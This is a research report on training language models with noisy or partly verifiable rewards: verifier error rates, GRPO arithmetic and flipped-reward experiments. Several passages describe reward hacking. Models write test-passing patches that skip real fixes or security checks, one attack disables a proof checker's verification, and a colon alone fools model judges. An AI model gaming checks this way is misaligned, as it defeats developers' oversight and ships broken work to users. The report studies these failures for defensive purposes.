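# Learning from partly verifiable and human-attested feedback: why the signal becomes noisier and more adversarial

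## What a training signal is, and three kinds of feedback

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding tools, after those models have learned to predict text from a large body of writing. The *training signal* consists of the rewards, labels or preferences used to update the system's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, developers convey what they want to the model mostly through this signal, so an error in the scores can become an error in the model's behaviour.

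For some tasks, a short program can compute the right score. For many others, nobody can fully check the outcome, and the score depends on incomplete tests, a second model's opinion or someone's unverified report. The difference matters now because AI has advanced fastest where success is easy to verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

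### How scores change behaviour

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*: a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A language model's rule is probabilistic, so the same question can draw many different answers, and training shifts their probabilities. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers one question G times, a scorer gives each answer i a reward r_i, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

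$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The result, A_i, is the answer's *advantage*. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much the policy gains from any one large change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

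In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 3.9. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Trained this way, with rewards computed by fixed rules, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, over 10,400 steps.

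The formula has no term for whether a rewarded answer is correct. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong and the scorer accepts one by mistake, that answer gets the same 3.9 as a lone correct answer would. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of scoring errors, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts. *DeepSeekMath* had already noted more generally that training methods fully trust the reward, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable on very complex tasks.

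One variant of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the lone answer's advantage from 3.9 to about 0.9. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the policy then learns less from hard questions that it answers correctly only once or twice. But an algorithm that learns a lot from a rare success also learns a lot from a rare error that looks like a success.

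### Two ways of producing the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people finding it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, let alone define "good" in a formula. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model usually gives each answer a score, r, and estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Finally, developers train the first model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. No person sees these answers before they are scored, so each score is a guess about what a rater would have chosen. Lambert also points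 out that the answer a rater chooses need not be correct, only preferable to the alternative shown.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually doesn't use a reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to sum all primes below 20, and a program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against tests. The team that coined the term, which included Lambert, first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name fits better because a checking function can accept many solutions when there is no single reference answer. It also avoids implying that the reward is always correct. *Ground truth* is whether an output is right, regardless of whether anyone can observe it, and a *verifier*, meaning any program or model that scores outputs, can get that wrong.

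### What stands behind a score

To judge how far to trust a particular score, it is more useful to know whether it is backed by a full check, a partial check or a person's word than whether the training recipe is called RLHF or RLVR.

A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies formal mathematics step by step, comes closest to a full check. If Lean accepts a proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem holds, however well or badly the proof is written. But Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean's core certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a mistake in translation can produce a theorem that is easier than the problem or impossible to prove.

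Most checks cover only part of what makes an output good, and the scores they produce are *partially verifiable feedback*. Software tests are the standard example. Lambert illustrates RLVR with a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number and three tests, which require it to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for every larger input would pass all three. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) state in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that the perfect verifier does not exist in practice, and that a finite set of tests does not establish that a program works on every input.

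Plesner and colleagues liken a set of tests to a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that a model judge applies to a response. Developers use rubrics to extend RLVR to domains such as finance and law, which Plesner and colleagues call semi-verifiable. One rubric that Lambert reprints accompanies a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. A judge can reliably count the artifacts, but it can judge much less reliably whether the response conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Only one of the ten criteria, an item about clear communication, mentions accuracy, and none requires the judge to confirm that the artifacts exist.

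Sometimes a score is based only on a person's statement that the output is good or that the promised result occurred. This is *human-attested feedback*, and the person who gives it is an *attester*, such as a paid rater, an expert, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or a manager who signs off a report. The attester may have checked the work carefully or never opened it, and the two cases look the same in the training data unless the developers collect more than the verdict.

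Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while feedback from AI judges has low noise and high bias, meaning that an AI judge tends to repeat the same mistakes where people's mistakes vary. This seems a fair starting point for raters who work honestly and independently, but it is little help in understanding those who don't. Even honest raters have trouble. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT responses so similar in content that choosing between them would give little information, and notes that a rater's preferences can shift while labelling many examples.

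Real tasks usually mix these kinds of feedback. In its final stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* combined rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another DeepSeek model, rather than human raters, judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without doing what its designers wanted.

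### True reward, observed reward and errors

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company runs a coding assistant and retrains it every week on three sources: test results for the code it wrote, a model judge's rubric scores for that code, and the approvals or rejections that users click at the end of a session. In a similar real case, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' interactions with its Composer model into a training signal and describes a process that yields a new version every five hours.

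Each piece of the assistant's work has a *true reward*, the score it deserves given what the designers intended, and an *observed reward*, the score the training process records. Both are easiest to think of as 0 or 1. A *false positive* is a wrong output that gets rewarded, such as a calendar program that passes the tests but breaks in leap years. A *false negative* is a correct output that gets rejected, such as a sound program that the judge marks down because its comments are in Portuguese.

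The false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that get a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of *right* outputs that do not. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and gets 100 right, and the tests have a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. They reward 90 of the right attempts and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. A third of the rewards therefore go to wrong attempts, even though the tests misjudge only about one attempt in 18. This share rises on harder tasks because more of the attempts are wrong.

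The effect of errors on training depends on their pattern as well as their number. An error is *random* if its chance depends only on whether the output is right, as when a user accidentally presses the reject button. It is *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the input or output, as when a checker always rejects "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi conclude that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. A policy that learns to write fractions avoids the checker's error and does no harm, but one that learns which incorrect programs pass the tests can score well without solving the task.

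All of these terms depend on which goal the designers choose. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct answer through flawed steps. Rewarding that answer is a false positive if the designers want sound reasoning, but not if they care only about the answer. The company with the coding assistant must similarly decide whether it wants to reward a program that works today but that nobody will be able to maintain next year.

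### A fall in approvals

Suppose 1,000 users each week say whether they approve of the assistant, and for months about 80% have approved. Then one week the rate drops to 70%. Chance differences in who answered would seldom move the rate by more than three or four points, so chance probably isn't the explanation. The test results and the judge's scores have not changed. The engineers suspect their latest update, so they give a random group of users the previous version, but its approval rate has also fallen to 70%.

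Perhaps the users' needs have changed. Many may have moved to a new release of a programming framework, so code that would have suited them a month ago no longer fits their projects. The company's tests, written for the old release, would still pass. If so, the rejections are accurate and are the only up-to-date information the company has, so the assistant should learn from them quickly.

The feedback may instead be corrupted. A redesign of the approval box may have put the rejection button where the approval button used to be, or a group of accounts may be rejecting everything out of spite or for gain. If users are as satisfied as before but one approval in eight is logged as a rejection, the number of approvals falls from 800 to 700. Training on those rejections would push the assistant away from code that its users like.

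Either way, the log contains 700 approvals and 300 rejections, and the engineers have to decide what to do with them before the next training run.

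## Where checkers go wrong when only part of a task can be verified

In the week when approvals fell to 70%, the coding assistant's test results and rubric scores did not change. The engineers could take this as a sign that the code was as good as before only if worse code would have lowered those scores, which depends on how tests and model judges fail. Researchers have measured this for a range of checkers and found that failures are common and often surprisingly mundane.

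### From an answer to a score

Before training starts, someone has to supply a reference for each task, such as a final answer or a set of tests. The policy then writes a response, a program extracts the part to be graded, and a checker compares that part with the reference. A mistake at any of these steps produces a wrong score. Gupta and Joshi add that a policy with enough access to its environment can also cause a wrong score by changing the check.

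Reference answers are wrong more often than one might expect. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL tasks, where a model turns a question into a database query. They also collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as bad labels, but 16.4% of these were right. Either the answer key was incomplete or the program that compared the answers with it had failed. Gupta and Joshi, who relay both figures, also list faulty references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems. When the key is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer and rewards any response that repeats the key's mistake.

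Even when the answer key is correct, a checker can reject a correct answer because of its formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a false negative. The four checker configurations tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Very few of the rejections were due to difficult mathematics. With the default settings of math-verify, an open-source checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Two configurations of math-verify disagreed on half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. The rates in a training run would not be exactly the same, because models produce some of these variants more often than others.

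Software tests have a different weakness. A wrong program can pass them, as the Fibonacci function in the previous section did. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a checker one-sided if its rejections are reliable but a non-negligible share of the responses it accepts are wrong. The share of wrong responses that such checkers catch varies widely. Public tests for coding problems caught 82–91%, and constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35–56%. A model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%, although its rejections were nearly always right.

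Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured what a determined attacker can get past the tests. The material was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 received each bug report, the tests and the start of the correct fix, and wrote patches meant to pass without solving the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, at least one patch passed and behaved differently from the correct fix. One of them set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the test. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks. (The figure of 28.5% in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from an earlier version of the audit. Rajan has since found that on three of the 14 tasks counted then, the only passing patches were the correct fix itself.)

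These rates may be too high, because a patch that differs from the reference may be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers them to 8.2% and 21.8%. A policy in training also would not see part of the solution. But similar patches appear even without an attacker. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from an open coding agent's training data, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One left a login endpoint without its HTTPS and signature checks.

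Tests can also reject correct solutions, for instance by requiring an error message in exact words that the task never specified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that most of the tasks in an audit of those models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

Finally, a policy that runs in the same environment as its checker may be able to tamper with it. Of the checkers in the previous section, Lean's proof checker came closest to a full check, but in one of Rajan's attacks on another benchmark, it accepted a proof after a custom proof command had switched off part of its core verification. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) used scripts to grade 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks and found exploits in 0% to 22.3% of runs, depending on the model. Tightening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models'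 success at the tasks, so tampering may be one of the easier problems to fix.

### When the criterion is wrong

A checker can apply its criterion perfectly and still mislead, because the criterion omits something the designers care about. For example, a program that runs three tests can correctly report that all three passed, even though the tests are incomplete. Rubrics can leave a much wider gap between the criterion and the goal than tests do.

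Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using a fairly accurate model judge to score its answers against rubrics. They then asked three frontier models to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Because the same three models judged both times, poor judging is unlikely to explain the reversal.

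The rubrics' weighting offers a better explanation. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding faults or getting verified facts right. It is fairly easy to list what a good medical answer should mention, but very hard to list every way it could mislead. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the rubric's weights and these changes is a correlation, and they did not rerun the training with reweighted rubrics. Still, the museum rubric in the previous section has the same imbalance.

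A similar problem occurs in code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR paid maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review patches written by AI models. Many patches that passed the tests would not be merged into the projects.

A better judge corrects only wrong verdicts, so it helps to know which of these problems caused a bad score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a more accurate judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality during medical training. Preventing the rest of the decline would have required a different rubric.

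### How often checkers err

The best source for directly comparing a rule-based checker with a language model is *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025), which scored answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with both. Its results, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, are at the top of the table below. A dash means the audit did not measure that kind of error or did not give a rate.

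| Checker and material | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| Four answer-checker configurations, rewritten right answers | – | 4.8% to 46.2% | Xin |
| Public tests, coding problems | 9–18% | – | *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* |
| Model checking its own olympiad answers | 87–91% | – | *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* |
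| Tests under attack, 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | On 22.4% of tasks; 57.8% with a stronger attacker | – | Rajan |
| Tests on SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed | – | On at least 59.4% of tasks | OpenAI |
| Weaker rubric judge (GPT-4o-mini), medicine | 10.3% of all verdicts | 6.8% of all verdicts | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Weaker rubric judge, science | 19.8% of all verdicts | 4.4% of all verdicts | Mahmoud and colleagues |
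| Stronger rubric judge (GPT-OSS-120B), medicine | 4.8% of all verdicts | 3.2% of all verdicts | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Stronger rubric judge, science | 5.5% of all verdicts | 2.4% of all verdicts | Mahmoud and colleagues |

The rows have different denominators, so they shouldn't be used to rank the checkers. The SWE-bench rows count tasks with at least one such error. The rubric rows count errors as a share of all verdicts, which makes them look smaller than the MATH-500 rates. For example, if the science answers had failed half of their criteria, the weaker judge would have wrongly credited 39.6% of those failed criteria.

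If the MATH-500 error rates held in training for the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at hard tasks, of which 100 are right, the rule checker would reward about 90 right attempts and no wrong ones. The model verifier would reward about 84 right attempts and 302 wrong ones, so nearly four in five of its rewards would go to wrong answers. The error rates could well be worse on harder tasks.

Besides the scores, each of these audits needed certified rewrites, a correct fix to run beside the patch, or a panel of stronger models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that some such outside standard is needed in general, because the data available during training are not enough to identify which wrong answers the verifier accepts. The outside standards have flaws too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured their judges against three other models, and no person labelled the patches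 that Rajan's reviewer model marked wrong. A second model, which could not see the first one's verdicts, put the share of wrong fixes at about 10% rather than 6.9%.

The pattern of a checker's errors also matters. In the controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), it mattered more than the number of errors.

### Why rules reject and judges accept

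An answer-matching rule accepts a response only if the extracted answer matches the reference after some normalization. Wrong answers rarely match by accident, but right answers can take many forms, such as "0.5" and "1/2", and whoever wrote the rule had to anticipate each one.

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* documents rule checkers rejecting correct answers across several mathematics datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers rule checkers accepted were right, but that the checkers accepted only 86–93% of the right answers in mathematics and 35–58% in general science. Science answers are probably harder to match because more of them are phrases rather than numbers. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct.

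A model judge reads the response and estimates whether it is good enough, so it can recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. But it can also accept a wrong response that looks like a right one. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had credited a rubric criterion that all three of their reference models rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had left unstated or unsupported. In the rest, it gave credit for a related idea or the right general topic.

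Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some LLM judges can be fooled into approving a response that contains only a colon.

There are many exceptions. One of the checkers that Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore rejected every off-by-one answer when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the right answer was 10,000 or more. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model-based verifier, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

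Who writes a test also matters. Tests usually accept too much, so Rajan had a model write extra ones to close the gaps. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the correct fix, typically because of a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. When a model judge decided that these tests blocked the bad patches, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a checker tests and who built it predict the direction of its errors better than whether it is a rule or a model.

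### Adding more judges

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a vote. This works well when their mistakes are independent, because most of them are then unlikely to be wrong on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent the mistakes of nine models from seven families are. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority verdict of 100 human annotators was treated as the correct answer.

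Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one judge erred tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For k judges with an average correlation of φ̄, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however large k becomes.

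The judges tended to be wrong on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%; on two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even for methods given the right answers.

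Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed on many of the items. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, and it stayed close to two across tasks on which the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as their weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, yet the mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

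Agreement between judges is still evidence that they are right. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on whether a response met a rubric criterion. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time and the best single judge 79.9%. A vote is therefore least useful on the disputed items, where a developer would most want it. Paying for a person or a stronger check on those items seems better than paying for a fifth judge.

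The same concern applies when a model judges its own work or that of a similar model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A panel of models related to the policy could share that preference, and no way of counting their votes would remove it.

### Errors on hard problems

An average error rate can hide a concentration of errors where they matter most. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026) studied verifiers that had no reference answer. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi take from that paper, one verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. This is probably because a verifier without a reference has to solve the problem itself, and on a hard problem it may get the answer wrong and then mark down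 a correct response that disagrees. These errors matter under GRPO because the policy would have learned most from a rare correct answer to a hard question.

Wrong answers also become harder to catch as the models that write them grow stronger, presumably because their mistakes are more convincing. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. They did not measure this during reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to be wary of accuracy figures obtained on earlier models' outputs. Even recent judges make many mistakes on difficult items. On the harder half of Pan and colleagues' benchmark, where guessing would score 50%, scores ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for OpenAI's o3. The o3 score is probably inflated, since o3 was one of the two models that set the labels.

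A task can also look hard because its tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. If at least 59.4% of those have tests that reject working solutions, then a model could write a good fix and get no credit on about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But by September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listing was 97.0%, so the leading model must have passed most of the faulty tests. Some of those tests presumably reject only certain correct solutions. But OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that can reproduce the original fix can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good one.

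## How random errors slow, stall or reverse learning

On hard tasks, a model verifier with the error rates measured on MATH-500 would give nearly four in five of its rewards to wrong answers, as calculated in the previous section. A policy trained on those rewards can still improve if the errors are random, because GRPO compares answers to the same question and the verifier is more likely to reward a right answer than a wrong one.

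### How errors shrink the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A wrong answer then earns an observed reward of a on average, and a right answer earns 1 − b. If a share p of the policy's answers to a question are wrong, the mean reward in a large group is

$$m = (1-p)(1-b) + p\,a = (1-b) - Jp, \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that is equally likely to reward right and wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the mean from every reward, which on average leaves

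$$\text{right: } (1-b) - m = Jp \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } a - m = -J(1-p)$$

With a perfect verifier, these averages would be p and −(1 − p). Random errors multiply both by J, so the gap between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to J.

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at hard tasks, 100 of them right, the tests' error rates of 5% and 10% give a J of 0.85. After subtracting the mean, the reward for a right attempt averages 0.765, compared with 0.9 under error-free tests, and the reward for a wrong attempt averages −0.085, compared with −0.1. The signal keeps 85% of its size because the mistaken rewards are spread thinly over 900 wrong attempts. For the two MATH-500 verifiers, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the model verifier.

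GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors can raise. El Mansouri and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that errors multiply the whole update by Jσ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. When half of the answers are right, the update keeps about 51% of its error-free size with the model verifier and about 90% with the rule checker. When only one answer in ten is right, those figures are about 31% and 94%. False positives therefore do the most damage on hard questions, where they make the rewards vary a lot even though nearly every answer is wrong.

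The same arithmetic applies to the coding assistant's users. If accidental clicks turn one in eight approvals into rejections, and no bad work gains approval, J is 0.875. The users' signal would be only an eighth weaker, provided that misclicks are equally likely on all good work.

### Learning, drift and anti-learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this result into an equation for how the share of bad outputs changes during training. In its simplest form it is

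$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every term except J is positive as long as the policy produces some right and some wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the share of bad outputs falls towards zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts with no average direction. If J is negative, the share of bad outputs rises towards one, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. This happens when the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, as it would if someone swapped the approve and reject labels in a log.

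The p²(1 − p)² term makes learning slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One reason is that GRPO compares answers within a group, and in these cases the answers differ little in correctness. Another is that a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when training adjusts the model. If the policy never produces a right answer, p stays at 1 however good the verifier is.

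Since J multiplies the whole equation, a lower J mainly slows learning. At J = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress. They summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. But the equation describes an average over very many samples. Real groups are small, so the policy also changes at random, and these random changes matter more when the signal is weaker.

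### Training on deliberately flipped rewards

To test such predictions, researchers take a checker they trust and corrupt some of its verdicts. Rad and colleagues did this while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and flipped all the test results for a question at once. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also flipped rewards a whole question at a time, but used mathematics problems and PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with a second network's estimate of the expected reward. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual answers to mathematics problems.

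| Source | Model and task | False positives, false negatives | J | Score after clean training | Score after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20%, 10% | 0.7 | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0%, 70% | 0.3 | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 70%, 0% | 0.3 | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 50%, 50% | 0 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
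| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 60%, 50% | −0.1 | 20.8% | 0.16% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 20%, 20% | 0.6 | 89.0% | Within 1 point of clean |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 30%, 30% | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40%, 40% | 0.2 | 75.9% (peak) | 72.0% (peak) |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 30%, 30% | 0.4 | – | 0% |
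| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |

Rad and colleagues' model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. It improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and got worse when J was negative, as the equation predicts. The equation predicts speed less well. At J = −0.1, anti-learning should have started at about a fifteenth of the pace of clean learning, but the model lost nearly all its ability in the same number of steps. One explanation Rad and colleagues offer is that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the length limit. Those answers score zero even when they are on the right track, which lowers J further.

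The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because one had only false negatives and the other only false positives. The standard deviation in the equation probably explains why the false positives were worse. At the model's starting success rate, it is about 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the false negatives. In theory, this order reverses late in training, when most answers are right, but these runs did not reach that stage.

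The small losses that Plesner and colleagues found are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval extends from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better, and it reflects only variation between training runs, all scored on the same 90 validation problems. Performance dropped much more at 40% noise. Even at 50% noise, where J is zero, the model's score rose from 49% before training to a peak of about 60%, probably because the experiment did not corrupt the penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

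J is a poor predictor of how much a particular model will lose. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, two models tested on the same benchmark at J = 0.3 lost 0.2 and 27.4 points. Losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points across all their uncorrected runs in the table's setting, where the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Lv and colleagues' Llama model fell to zero at J = 0.4, although Qwen2.5-7B did well at J = 0.2. They attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, arguing that a strong model's wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding one by mistake does little harm. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B lost so much more than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

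### Flipping a whole group's scores

Plesner and colleagues fixed the flip rate at 10% and compared noise that affects every answer to a question in the same way with noise that affects each answer separately. The shared noise lowered the peak scores of their two main models by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and the separate noise lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most settings had only one or two runs, but both models showed the same pattern.

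Suppose a flip turns every reward r in a group into 1 − r. The mean m becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

At f = 0.1, 80% of the signal remains. The feedback on a question is sometimes entirely backwards, but Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a question came up, so the feedback was correct more often than it was backwards.

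Separate flips distort the comparison within the group. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer's advantage would normally be 3.9. Whole-group flips at a 10% rate lower its average to 3.1. Separate flips at the same rate lower it to about 2.3, because one or two wrong answers usually get a reward as well. If all 16 answers are wrong, a whole-group flip gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Separate flips reward at least one wrong answer in 81% of such groups, and training then reinforces whichever answers were rewarded by chance. These errors eventually cancel out, but training may end before they do.

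Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that, in a training run of fixed length, flipping rewards for single outputs does more harm than flipping them for whole questions. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, so they flipped whole questions. They thought flipping single outputs would only make rewards sparser and slow training a little, but it also rewards wrong answers.

Real checkers' errors probably fall somewhere between these two patterns. Gupta and Joshi report that in a second audit by Xin, errors within groups of eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this may reflect how hard the question was. Even errors shared by a whole group rarely reverse the comparison between right and wrong answers. A checker that can't read the correct form of an answer, for example, rejects every answer in the group, which erases the comparison. Plesner and colleagues analyze a checker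 that decides separately whether to fail all right answers in a group and whether to pass all wrong ones. If each happens 10% of the time, 81% of comparisons are unaffected, 18% disappear and only 1% are reversed. The average signal is again 80% of its clean size, so two checkers with the same error rates can affect a policy's training quite differently.

### Why a slower run can end lower

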